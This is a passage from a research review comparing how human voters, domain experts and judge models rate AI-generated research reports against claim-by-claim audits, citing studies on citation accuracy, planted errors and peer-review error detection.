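A larger number of citations counts against an answer here, although Zhao and colleagues found a slight advantage on the same platform. The diversity formula may explain the difference. Citing every source twice as often doubles the number of citations but leaves diversity unchanged, so once the regression holds diversity constant, a higher count mostly means more repetition of the same sources. Citing a new source usually raises both measures, and the two effects partly cancel out. Researchers probably disliked repeated citations rather than larger numbers of references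 in general.

Hou and colleagues found the same pattern in ResearchQA, a smaller collection in which annotators with doctoral-level training compared answers from two models. The effects across its 169 pairs were larger, at +11.7 points for diversity and −6.5 for the number of citations, but much less certain. These annotators also penalised mismatches between the text and the reference list, such as a numbered citation with no matching entry. Each standard deviation of extra mismatches lowered an answer's chance of winning by 10.1 points. None of the four open language models that judged the same pairs showed a comparable penalty, so a judge model may miss a defect that bothers human readers.

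Readers can see a mismatch on the page, though, without opening a source. Hou and colleagues didn't test whether the cited papers backed the claims. They warn that even experts can judge citation quality lazily or by heuristics.

*OmniScientist* (2025) reports contrary evidence from its own voting platform, which has the confusingly similar name of ScienceArena and drew its voters from PhD students and faculty members. In the literature-review category, the number of citations had an "almost decisive effect" on votes, especially when one answer had far more than the other. Answers that cited fewer works but discussed them in more depth often lost. This evidence is weaker than either regression because it consists of a description of the voting data and a few individual cases, such as a review with only five references. Still, it suggests that a long reference list can sway academics too.

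### Why the public and researchers might vote differently

Expertise may help explain this, but if *OmniScientist* is right, it can't be enough, because that study's voters were academics too. Researchers who know a field may remember that a paper doesn't say what the answer claims. SciArena also shows citations by author and year, so they could spot a misplaced one without opening the paper. A stronger test would have experts both judge the whole answer and label its separate items, as some studies of longer reports do.

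The task probably matters as well. People who ask for a literature review want coverage of the field, and a review with five references is likely to be poor, so voters who count references may be using a reasonable shortcut. But on SciArena, about a third of questions ask for an explanation of a concept and only 5% ask for papers on a topic. Both models also write from the same retrieved passages, so a longer reference list doesn't mean that one of them searched more widely.

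On Search Arena, the models do their own searching, and users seem to prefer answers based on wider searches. Perplexity's Sonar Pro won 63.9% of its contests on the high search setting and 57.6% on the medium one. The regression controls for each model's average strength, but not for how much the model found on a particular question. An answer with many citations, some of them irrelevant, could therefore also be richer, which would give users good reason to prefer it. This would explain at least part of the coefficient of 0.27 without assuming that users are gullible.

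There is less evidence that the interface is responsible. Miroyan and colleagues randomly showed citations in either the provider's own style or a standard one, and the style made no significant difference to the votes. Zhao and colleagues removed bold text, bullet points and other formatting from every answer. This may have helped voters focus on the content, which would fit the weaker preference for long answers on SciArena, but researchers might care less about length anyway.

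The last possible explanation is time. Search Arena lets people vote at any point in a conversation, even if they haven't opened any sources. Liu and colleagues' workers, whose task was to check citations, took about four minutes to rate an answer and go through its references. Reports from research agents take far longer. At a minute each, the 117 pairs of claim and source in an average Qwen report would take nearly two hours to check. Few voters seem likely to do this, whatever their expertise, so votes on long reports probably reveal even less about citations than votes on short answers do.

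The platforms differ in all four respects, and none of these studies showed the same answers to both groups. Task and expertise look like the strongest explanations, but the votes can't separate their effects. Experiments that plant known errors in a text are a better way to find out what readers notice.

### Working links and relevant pages

Opening a source doesn't help much if the reader only glances at it. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) checked the citations in reports from 14 models in three steps. They first tested whether each link worked. A judge model then assessed whether the page was on the same topic as the claim, and finally whether it supported the specific facts. The table shows six of the models, including the highest and lowest scorers on the last step.

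| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page backs the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

At least 94% of links worked for 12 of the 14 models, but the share of claims that passed the fact check ranged from 24% to 77%. Someone clicking through GPT-5.4's citations would nearly always find a live page on the right subject, even though more than half of its claims fail the fact check. Models that cite relevant pages more often do tend to score higher on the fact check, with a rank correlation of about 0.67 across the 14 models, compared with 0.31 for working links. But relevance doesn't help a reader find the claims that fail within a report when nearly all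 the pages are on topic.

When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on how many times a model could use its search tools from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's fact-check score fell from 79% to 17% and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%. The scores for working links and relevant pages stayed above 92%, so a reader who judged the reports by their links and the relevance of the cited pages would not notice that they had become less reliable. Onweller and colleagues suggest that models struggle to keep facts straight when they draw on many sources.

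The fact-check scores are probably too low. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the method applies it to all the uncited sentences before it, some of which it may not have been meant to cover. This rule could also cause part of the decline if more searching leads to longer passages with a single citation at the end. In addition, the judge model fails a claim when it is uncertain, and human reviewers examined only 50 to 100 of its decisions. The samples may also be smaller than the 130 questions in the study's description. The share of questions on which each model produced a properly cited report is always a multiple of one in thirty, which suggests about 30 questions per model.

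Onweller and colleagues warn that working links and relevant pages may create a "false sense of trust", but they didn't test this on readers. The irrelevant citations on Search Arena make this effect plausible. Miroyan and colleagues looked at examples and found pages loosely connected to the claim and claims that went slightly beyond their source. A user would have to read the page closely to notice either problem.

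## Experts who judged the same work as a whole and item by item

In three studies from 2026, each expert read a piece of work closely, rated it overall and labeled its separate points, so a disagreement between the rating and the labels can't come from a difference between readers. The ratings and labels agreed well in two of the studies, and in the third, agreement depended on the expert.

### Peer reviews of scientific papers

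One of the three is about peer reviews, which are shorter than research reports but also consist of separate points that can be right or wrong. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) used 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, which had published the human referees' reviews. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro reviewed the same manuscripts, with access to the supplementary files and code, and could make up to five criticisms per paper. Kim and colleagues split the human reviews into single criticisms. Then 45 scientists, matched to the papers by subfield, spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from the human and AI reviews.

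The scientists first decided whether each criticism was correct, meaning that the problem exists in the paper and the reviewer states it clearly. They scored correct criticisms from 0 to 2 for significance. If a criticism scored at least 1, they also decided whether the reviewer gave enough evidence for it. A criticism counted as "fully positive" if it was correct, scored 2 for significance and had enough evidence.

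The scientist who labelled every criticism of a paper then picked the best and worst human reviews of it and decided which AI reviews were at least as good as each.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0 to 2) | Enough evidence | Fully positive | At least as good as best human review | At least as good as worst human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% | – | – |
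| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% | 48.6% | 73.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% | 32.1% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% | 30.3% | 59.6% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% | – | – |

The overall judgements and the share of fully positive criticisms put the three AI systems in the same order. The human reviews that the scientists picked as best also have a higher share of fully positive criticisms than those they picked as worst. Kim and colleagues conclude that the overall judgements closely track the item ratings.

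The overall and item-by-item judgments agree on how the reviewers rank, but less closely on how good each one is. Claude and Gemini had about the same share of fully positive criticisms as the best human reviewer, but the scientists considered the models' reviews as good as the best human review on less than a third of papers.

The number of useful points probably explains part of this difference. Human referees were not limited to five criticisms, and the best human reviews contain about 5.0 fully positive criticisms per reading, compared with 2.2 to 2.4 for the AI reviews and 2.2 for the worst human reviews. Scientists would therefore rank the AI reviews level with the worst human review if they counted useful points, but level with the best or above it if they went by the percentage. The overall judgements fall between these two rankings. Similarly, rubric scores in the benchmarks were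 more consistently related to the number of supported claims than to the percentage of claims that were supported.

The best human review is also hard to beat, because the scientist chose it from up to three. With three reviews, an AI reviewer exactly as good as the average referee would beat the best one only 25% of the time and the worst one 75% of the time. Ties would raise both figures. Claude's results, 32.1% and 68.8%, are close to these. GPT-5.2 did better against the best human review than an average referee would.

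How reviewers rank in an item check also depends on which qualities it measures. All three AI systems had a higher share of incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer, by 6 to 10 percentage points, so an audit limited to correctness would rank them all lower. They compensate by raising more significant problems. Even in the best human reviews, 92.3% of criticisms are correct but only 48.2% are fully positive, mostly because the rest deal with minor matters. A reader who wants important problems could reasonably be disappointed with a review that is almost entirely correct.

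The item labels are also not fully reliable. A second scientist rated the criticisms of 27 papers and agreed with the first on 85.8% of the labels for correctness. Most criticisms are correct, so two people would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, is only 0.28. Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, which is better suited to labels this unbalanced and is 0.82 here. The scientists agreed on 59.9% of the labels for significance, which has three levels.

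### Agreement within one expert and between two

Overall and item-by-item grades should agree more when one expert gives both, because the expert applies the same knowledge, standards and leniency each time. Someone who thinks a point is trivial, for example, won't give a review much credit for it. Kim and colleagues' scientists also gave their overall judgement right after labelling the criticisms, so they may have based it partly on their own labels. An expert who forms an overall impression first may instead give a well-written answer the benefit of the doubt on its details.

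Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026), in *EuroExec*, provide the numbers to estimate how large this effect is. They recruited 47 experts in finance, marketing, business and product management, who wrote 413 questions based on cases from their own careers in Europe. Six models answered the questions, and two experts graded each answer without knowing which model had written it. Every expert used three methods:

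- a ranking of the six answers by preference
- a rubric with five criteria (domain knowledge, fit with local rules and customs, reasoning, communication and practicality), each marked from 1 to 5
- a checklist of 5 to 10 things that the question's author considered essential, each marked as met, partly met or missed.

The checklist tests whether an answer contains what it should, unlike a claim audit, so an answer could meet every item and still include false statements elsewhere. The models also had no search tools, so there were no sources to check. Grading the six answers to one question took about five hours.

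Arnal and colleagues compare rankings with Kendall's tau, another rank correlation. It takes every pair of answers and counts how often two rankings put them in the same order:

*tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) ÷ all pairs*

If there are no ties, a tau of 0.34 means that two rankings agree on 67% of pairs and disagree on 33%, because tau is the difference between those two shares. The last column below gives the percentage of agreement for each value.

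| Rankings compared | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| One expert's preferences and own rubric marks | 0.77 | 89% |
| One expert's preferences and own checklist | 0.67 | 84% |
| One expert's rubric marks and own checklist | 0.68 | 84% |
| Two experts' preferences | 0.34 | 67% |
| Two experts' rubric marks | 0.35 | 68% |
| Two experts' checklists | 0.43 | 72% |

An expert's preferences agree much better with the same expert's checklist than with another expert's preferences. Two experts agree most when they use the checklist, which makes sense because its items leave less room for taste. Their 67% agreement on preferences is close to the 68.44% in *DeepResearch Bench*.

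Two experts' marks for the same answer correlate at 0.29 on the rubric and 0.52 on the checklist. If these are the reliabilities of the two scores and their errors are independent, the formula for noise puts the highest possible correlation between rubric and checklist at the square root of 0.29 × 0.52, or about 0.39. When the same expert gives both scores, the correlation is 0.69. The extra correlation has to come from something the two scores share because the same person gave both.

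This isn't necessarily bias, because two experts may reasonably disagree about what a business case requires and each may apply their own view consistently. But studies in which one person gives both grades probably overstate how well a reader's rating would match an independent auditor's results. A better test would compare one expert's preferences with the other expert's checklist for the same answers.

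Averaging over all the questions removes most of these personal differences. The average preference rank, rubric mark and checklist score put the six models in the same order, from Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top to Mistral Large at the bottom. Scores in *DeepResearch Bench* also agreed more closely when compared by system than by individual report.

Answers written by human experts scored only slightly higher than Fable 5's on the rubric but much higher on the checklist. Fable 5 averaged 4.14 out of 5 on the rubric and met 61.9% of the checklist. On a subset of 33 questions, the human answers scored 4.33 and met 94.9%.

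Part of that gap comes from the study's design. The people who wrote the questions also wrote the human answers, so they knew what the checklist required. They also had to rewrite any question on which a smaller model met more than 60% of the checklist, which probably lowered the other models' scores too. However, experts who didn't know which answer was human ranked it first 74% of the time. Their preferences support the checklist result that the human answers were clearly better, and the rubric average hides this difference.

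### What experts' preferences depend on

Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, studied reports by research agents, mostly on questions in computer science. They asked whether experts' preferences are a good way to validate ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark in which a judge model scores reports on coverage (the share of necessary points a report includes), relevance (the share of its paragraphs that address the question), citation precision and citation recall.

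The five experts came from a freelancing platform, and four had doctorates. In the first round, they ranked three reports at a time on 200 questions, with two experts for each question. The experts could rank either report in a pair higher or call a tie, and they agreed only 55% of the time.

In two smaller rounds, the same expert judged the reports both item by item and as a whole. The expert marked irrelevant paragraphs in each report, rated its coverage and checked five to eight of its central claims against their citations, then ranked the three reports on each question. One round covered 20 questions close to the experts' own fields, and the other covered 25 questions that the experts wrote about topics they knew very well. Together, the two rounds produced 135 pairs of reports.

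The table shows how the judge model's scores correlate with the experts' preferences and with the experts' marks for the same quality. The first number in each cell is for questions near the expert's field, and the second is for questions the expert wrote.

| Judge model's score | Correlation with the expert's preference | Correlation with the expert's own mark |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.00 / 0.09 | 0.49 / 0.21 |
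| Relevance | 0.00 / −0.02 | 0.26 / 0.23 |
| Citation precision | 0.38 / 0.22 | 0.32 / 0.27 |
| Citation recall | 0.31 / 0.29 | 0.59 / 0.43 |
| Average of the four | 0.50 / 0.25 | 0.42 / 0.33 |

The judge model's marks for coverage agree fairly well with the experts' own marks on questions near their field, but they are unrelated to which report the experts preferred. A check can therefore measure a quality reasonably well even when that quality has little to do with the overall rating. If Hwang and colleagues had compared the judge model's marks only with the experts' preferences, they might have concluded that the model couldn't measure coverage.

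The experts tended to prefer reports with better citation scores, which fits researchers' votes on SciArena better than the public's votes on Search Arena. But they had just checked the citations, which may have made citations more important in their rankings. In the first round, where the experts only ranked reports, a repeat run of the judge model gave weaker correlations between preference and the two citation scores, at 0.15 and 0.20. This is only weak evidence, because the questions differed between rounds and the later samples are small. Still, a reader who rates a report without checking its claims may well care less about them than one who has just finished an audit.

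The experts also disagreed about what makes a report good. Hwang and colleagues compared each expert's preferences with that expert's own marks. One expert's preferences mostly matched their marks for relevance and coverage, while another's matched their marks for citation recall and relevance. Whether an overall rating agrees with the audit may therefore depend on which expert gives it.

The judge model's average score matched the experts' preferences less closely when the experts had more expertise in the question. The correlation was 0.50 on questions near their field but 0.25 on questions they had written themselves. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the judge model resembles a general researcher more than a specialist. Specialists may expect more support for a claim because they know what the literature contains.

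In a separate check, 15 researchers in AI and language processing examined 80 claims from the reports, along with excerpts from the cited sources. They agreed with the judge model 69% of the time on whether the citations fully supported a claim, and 75% of the time on whether a particular citation supported it. In 85% of the disagreements over full support, the judge model passed a claim that the researcher failed. The judge model was therefore more lenient on about 26% of all the claims and stricter on about 5%, which would make its share of fully supported claims roughly 22 points higher than the researchers'. By contrast, the fact-checker in *DeepResearchEval* was stricter than its experts. The 15 researchers did not rate whole reports, so this check tests the audit but not its agreement with overall ratings.

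Agreement also depends on how similar the systems are in quality. When Hwang and colleagues looked only at the two best systems, which were close in quality, the experts agreed with each other on 55.3% of pairs and the judge model agreed with the experts on 43.4%. For the best and worst systems, the figures were 73.1% and 83.7%. The models in *EuroExec* ranged widely in quality, which may be one reason for the high agreement there. A low correlation in a study of similar systems therefore doesn't show that its grading methods are worse.

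### Sound details and weak conclusions

When different people grade a report as a whole and item by item, it can impress one group while the other finds many errors in it. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name from Edison Scientific. It takes a dataset and a research goal, spends up to 12 hours analysing the data and reading papers, and writes reports in which every statement cites either a paper or a piece of analysis. Scientists checked 102 statements from three of these reports without seeing the cited papers or code. They tried to reproduce each result or find support for it in the literature, and judged 79.4% of the statements accurate.

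Accuracy depended heavily on the type of statement. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| Type of statement | Checked | Accurate | Share accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 55 | 47 | 85.5% |
| Finding from the literature | 28 | 23 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining the two | 19 | 11 | 57.9% |

The figure for interpretations is imprecise because it is based on only 19 statements (the 95% range is about 36% to 77%). The gap between interpretations and the other kinds of statement is probably still real, and Mitchener and colleagues give a plausible reason for it. They write that Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones, and the checkers noticed that it makes claims that are too strong.

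The overall verdicts, from academic groups that worked with Kosmos on their own research problems, were much more favourable. On average, the groups estimated that the findings of one full run would have taken them 6.1 months to produce. They rated the depth of reasoning behind the valuable findings as moderate to high, and the novelty of those findings as moderate to complete.

These results don't necessarily conflict. The groups were asked about the *valuable* findings, and a run can produce a few of those among many mistakes. Mitchener and colleagues also argue that the system is valuable because it can uncover true and interesting phenomena, not because it is always accurate. But a section of a Kosmos report that presents one discovery contains about 25 claims. At the average accuracy, about five would be wrong, and the errors would be most common among the interpretations, which readers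 are most likely to remember. Scientists who use the report still have to find out which claims are wrong.

The favourable verdicts also deserve some caution, because several members of the groups are co-authors of the paper and it is difficult to estimate how long one's own work would have taken. The verdicts come from seven runs, while the statements come from three reports that Mitchener and colleagues chose as representative, so the study can't show whether the reports that impressed the groups most were also the most accurate.

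In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026), AI systems have similar trouble drawing conclusions. The benchmark uses reviews from Cochrane, an organisation whose experts collect the studies on a medical question and weigh the evidence. AI systems answer the same question in a paragraph, and a judge model compares the single facts in that paragraph with the Cochrane review. Precision depends mainly on the share of the system's facts that the review supports, with an extra penalty for contradictions:

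*precision = share of facts supported × (1 − share of facts contradicted)*

Recall is the share of the facts in the review's conclusions that the system's answer covers. F1 combines precision and recall into a score from 0 to 1. To stop systems from copying the answer, Jung and colleagues blocked access to the Cochrane reviews and to anything published after them. OpenAI's o3-deep-research did best of the eight systems in the main test, with an F1 of 0.337. A newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, reached 0.411.

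These scores may understate the quality of the answers, because a true fact that is missing from the Cochrane review also lowers precision. Contradictions are a clearer sign of problems, and between 44.8% and 84.0% of answers in the main test contained at least one, depending on the system and whether it could find the Cochrane review. OpenEvidence, a tool for doctors, had a precision of 0.580, higher than Google's AI search products, but 50.8% of its answers contradicted the review at least once, even though it could look the review up.

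Jung and colleagues traced 20 poor answers back through the systems' search records. In 18 of them, the system went wrong when it combined the evidence, for example by sounding confident about findings that were very uncertain. Only 6 involved a failure to find or choose the right sources, and some answers had both problems. This fits the Kosmos results, where interpretations failed more often than single findings.

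In the health study, doctors checked individual facts but did not rate whole answers. Two doctors labelled 129 facts for precision and 119 for recall, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two agreed on 69% of the precision labels, and each fact took about six minutes. At that speed, checking an answer with 30 facts would take three hours, which helps explain why few of the studies so far had specialists both give an overall rating and check every claim.

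### Completed work that experts rejected

The opposite disagreement occurs when experts judge a piece of work to be poor as a whole even though its separate parts hold up. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes what looks like such a case. The researchers gave an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, and computing power for experiments. It completed all of the engineering without human help. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions, and rejected both.

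| Criterion | Paper 1 | Paper 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

However, Kirgis and colleagues did not report an audit of the papers' claims, and working code doesn't show that those claims are well supported. The reviewers complained that the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence. The agent had tested its ideas on small datasets, some of them artificial, and presented the negative results as real findings. Some of those claims might also have failed a careful audit. The study therefore shows that competent engineering doesn't guarantee good research, but it doesn't show that a report can pass a claim audit and still deserve rejection.

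The agent's revisions suggest how the second situation could arise. The agent had to send its drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found. It mostly responded by adding caveats to its findings instead of rethinking the research. A caveat can make an overstated claim accurate, so this kind of revision should improve audit results, but it doesn't help a reader who wanted an answer to the research question.

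The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way, so they may have been harsher than other reviewers would be. Reviews are also noisy. Kirgis and colleagues recount that NeurIPS twice had two committees review the same submissions, and about half of the variation in scores was subjective, which corresponds to a reliability of roughly 0.5. But scores of 1 and 2 out of 6 leave little doubt, and a second attempt at one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had similar results.

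Elicit, a commercial research tool, may be another example of a system with good item scores but a poor overall rating. Of the six systems Hwang and colleagues compared, it ranked second on the benchmark, where citations make up half the score, but fifth in the experts' preferences. Excluding Elicit raises the rank correlation between benchmark scores and expert preferences from 0.40 to 0.70.

This doesn't prove that experts dislike well-supported reports, for two reasons. First, Hwang and colleagues put all the reports into the same format, which may have made Elicit's harder to read than its designers intended. Second, Elicit's citation scores may have been too high. The researchers who checked single claims also found Elicit's reports confusing, and their agreement with the judge model on full support rose from 69% to 75% when its reports were excluded. When the researchers and the model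 disagreed, the model was usually more lenient.

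## Experiments with planted errors and known answers

Two reports that differ in accuracy usually differ in length, style and coverage too, so comparing real reports can't show which difference affected a rating. Experimenters can avoid this problem by adding errors to a copy of a report and changing nothing else. If the copy reliably gets a lower overall rating, the errors are the likely cause. If it doesn't, the rater either missed the errors or gave them little weight.

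### How a planted-error test works

The Tolverton passage gives 30,000 tram passengers a day, although its source gives 13,000. An experimenter could write a second version with the correct figure and have raters score both. The two versions have the same sentences and citations, so style can't explain a difference in their scores. A simple measure of the effect is:

*relative fall = (score of the sound version − score of the flawed version) ÷ score of the sound version*

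This design needs no audit, because the experimenter already knows where the errors are. Noisy ratings are also less of a problem than they are for a correlation, because noise makes each score less certain but doesn't shrink the average difference between the versions.

In the reverse test, the experimenter makes the report longer or adds headings without changing the argument, then checks whether the rating rises.

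If flawed versions of reports often score higher than the sound ones, the rating doesn't reflect the errors, however serious they are. It is harder to say how far a score should fall, since one wrong passenger figure matters less than a wrong conclusion.

### Fluent reports with broken reasoning

In *DREAM*, Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues (2026) had an open research agent write two reports from the same source material on each of 10 questions, such as how a 10% price cut would affect an online shop's sales next month. One report was soundly argued, and the other was just as fluent but contained deliberate flaws such as circular reasoning, unsupported causal claims and cherry-picked evidence.

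The flawed reports scored only about 9% lower than the sound ones on the rubric from *DeepResearch Bench*, and several scored higher than their sound counterparts. On DREAM's own measure of reasoning, the flawed reports scored about 40% lower on average. To produce this score, an AI agent with search tools writes difficult questions about the topic and a plan for checking how the report deals with each. A second agent carries out the plan, looks for outside evidence and deducts points from 10 for gaps in the logic, unsupported inferences and ignored counter-evidence.

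Part of the difference between 9% and 40% comes from the older rubric's scale, which compares a report with a reference and so makes every fall look smaller. If the sound report was as good as the reference, a 9% drop on this scale, from 50 to 45.5, means the underlying mark fell by about 17%. The rubric also gives marks for coverage, readability and following instructions, which bad reasoning needn't affect. But neither point explains why some flawed reports scored higher.

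DREAM's measure also had an advantage, because its list of deductions closely matches the flaws that Ben Avraham and colleagues planted. A fairer test would use flaws chosen by someone else. The experiment included only 10 pairs, and no human ratings of them. It is therefore better evidence that the older rubric can miss bad reasoning than that DREAM's measure would catch it in ordinary reports.

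### Reports that are out of date

A second experiment used old information instead of planted flaws. Ben Avraham and colleagues chose 20 questions whose answers change quickly and had the agent write three reports on each. One report used current information from December 2025. For the other two, they blocked anything published after the start of January 2025 and the start of January 2024, respectively.

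| Average score | Current | Nothing after January 2025 | Nothing after January 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, older rubric | 50.02 | 50.04 | 44.81 |
| Insight, older rubric | 50.54 | 48.78 | 41.68 |
| Key facts covered, DREAM's checklist | 79.35 | 44.80 | 22.34 |

On comprehensiveness, the report that was almost a year out of date beat the current one on 10 of the 20 questions, which is no better than chance. The older rubric did penalise the oldest reports, but less than the averages suggest. One of them, on the civil war in Sudan, scored zero on all three measures, probably because the agent failed to produce a usable report. Without that question, the oldest reports' average comprehensiveness score is 47.2.

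The criteria explain this result. For a question about the deadline for selling TikTok's American business, one criterion in the older rubric is whether the report identifies the law behind the sale, which it can do with old information. DREAM's checklist includes whether the report gives January 23, 2026 as the current deadline, which requires recent information. On a question about the current pope, the two outdated reports covered none of the key facts on the checklist, yet their comprehensiveness scores were five to seven points higher than the up-to-date report's.

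Outdated reports were bound to do badly on a checklist of recent facts, so the large fall on DREAM's measure is no surprise. The more interesting result is that a judge model without search tools can catch outdated information if it is given the current facts. An agent had looked up the facts for the checklist beforehand, and the judge only had to compare the report with them.

Ben Avraham and colleagues also tested audits. They wrote 15 pairs of claims, one true and one false, and gave each claim a web page that supported it. One false claim was that drivers must change their engine oil every 3,000 miles. The score from *DeepResearch Bench*'s citation check stayed at about 100% regardless of how many claims were false, while the score from a check that searched for other evidence fell almost in line with the number of false claims. This was an easy test for the wider search because some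 of the falsehoods, such as a flat Earth, are famous. A few others are more disputed than plainly wrong, such as the claim that electric cars "may increase emissions".

### Longer reports and missing logic

Judge models also respond to changes that add nothing to a report. *ReportLogic* (Zhao, Huan and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from SciArena's, studied whether judge models can distinguish a sound argument from a well-presented one. Its benchmark covers how well a reader can follow and check a report's reasoning, but not whether the report's facts are true.

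They had Gemini 2.5 Pro alter reports from a sample of 300. Some alterations damaged one aspect of the logic, for example by removing the step that connects the evidence to a conclusion. Others changed only the presentation:

- restating points in other words to make the report longer
- adding headings, numbering and signposts
- labelling existing statements as "evidence"
- spelling out causal links that the report already implied
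- strengthening its hedges and general statements about limitations.

Two trained annotators checked every altered report and kept only those where the change affected nothing else and was noticeable but not glaring. Judge models then compared each altered report with the original.

Making a report longer was the most reliable way to get the judge models to prefer it. Extra headings and "evidence" labels also had some effect, and stronger hedging had the least. Even a judge model that the team had trained specifically to assess logic tended to prefer longer reports.

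The hedging result applies only to a more cautious tone. *ReportLogic* rightly counts the opposite change, weakening a report's qualifications, as a logical defect. For example, changing a source's "the drug may reduce pain" to "the drug reduces pain" makes the report sound more confident, but the source doesn't support the stronger claim. An experiment on confident tone therefore has to keep the strength of each claim fixed, which is difficult because readers judge that strength partly by the tone.

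Judge models differed a lot in how well they detected damaged logic. DeepSeek-V3 was the easiest to fool on nearly all of the benchmark's eight criteria, while GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-Max did much better. OpenAI's o3, a model built for multi-step reasoning, had particular trouble detecting missing links between evidence and conclusions. Zhao, Huan and colleagues suggest that it fills in the missing step itself and so overlooks the gap, which would mean that better reasoning can make a judge too lenient.

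When some judge models detected a defect, they also lowered their marks on unrelated criteria. Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3 did this most, while o3 mostly lowered the mark for the affected criterion. Psychologists call this spillover a halo effect. Eight marks from one judge may therefore contain less separate information than they seem to, because each partly reflects a general impression.

For every pair, the judges had a rubric written by another model that had seen both versions, and it included pointers to the passages worth comparing. Most readers don't get this much help, and judges without it would probably miss more. The success rates for the two kinds of alteration aren't comparable, because a tie counted as a failure by the judge when the logic was damaged but not when only the presentation had changed.

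### Peer reviewers and manuscripts with known flaws

Medical journals ran planted-error experiments on human readers long before AI wrote reports. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues randomly assigned 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ* to one of two kinds of training or to none. The reviewers then assessed papers that were based on three real clinical trials and contained errors the experimenters had inserted. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, a later article on the failings of peer review, each paper had nine major errors and five minor ones, and 418 to 522 reviewers examined it.

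The reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. They missed about two thirds of the major errors. Training made little difference. A later Cochrane review of ten studies also concluded that training may improve error detection only slightly.

The error reviewers noticed most often was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection had spotted it, compared with less than 40% of the other reviewers. The simplest explanation is that noticing a serious flaw leads to a harsher verdict, although reviewers who had already decided to reject a paper also had a reason to list more faults. Either way, an overall rating can be right without a complete audit, because a reviewer who found only a few of the errors in one of these papers could still be right to reject it if one of them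 was serious enough.

An earlier trial suggests that verdicts also depend on things other than the errors. Godlee and colleagues (1998), in *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers*, sent 420 reviewers a paper that a journal had accepted, after adding weaknesses to it. Some reviewers knew who the authors were and others didn't. The 221 who replied commented on about two of the weaknesses each, with no significant difference between the two groups. But the odds of recommending rejection were half as high among reviewers who didn't know the names (95% range 0.3 to 1.0). For example, if half of the reviewers who knew the names had recommended rejection, a third of those who didn't would have done so. This finding is tentative because the range just reaches 1, which would mean no effect.

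These trials may overstate how well people would do with AI-written research reports. A specialist can spot a flaw in a study's method by reading the paper alone, but a wrong figure in a research report often looks the same as a correct one, so readers have to check the source to find it.

Even errors that are visible on the page can take work to find. *ReportLogic* describes an AI-written report on China's social classes that gives the size of each class separately. Three classes make up 1%, 10% and 45% of households, and the lowest group makes up about 25%. Another has about 80 million households, which is also 25%, since the report equates 3.2 million households with 1%. These five shares add up to 106%, before counting the richest class. Each figure looks reasonable, so a reader notices the problem only by adding them up. When three trained annotators compared reports using a detailed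 rubric, they agreed least on internal consistency. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.42 on this criterion and between 0.68 and 0.78 on the other seven.

### How readers infer accuracy

Readers who can't check every claim have to estimate a report's accuracy from visible features such as its length, structure, tone and number of citations. Good presentation can be evidence of accuracy, because people who are careful with their facts are often careful with their writing too.

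Good presentation is weaker evidence of accuracy when a language model writes the report. Suppose that half of 100 human-written reports are accurate, and that 40 of the 50 accurate reports are well presented but only 10 of the 50 inaccurate ones are. A reader who trusts the well-presented reports will be right 80% of the time. Now suppose that a language model writes the reports, and that 48 of the accurate ones and 45 of the inaccurate ones are well presented. The same reader will be right only 52% of the time (48 out of 93). These numbers are invented, but the conclusion holds whenever presentation depends less on accuracy in AI-written reports than in human-written ones.

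If raters work this way, planting errors without changing the style should affect their ratings little, and changing the style without changing the content should affect them more. The results for judge models in *DREAM* and *ReportLogic* broadly fit both predictions, as do the public's votes for answers with irrelevant citations. The peer-review trials show only that expert readers miss most errors, not that they rely on presentation instead.

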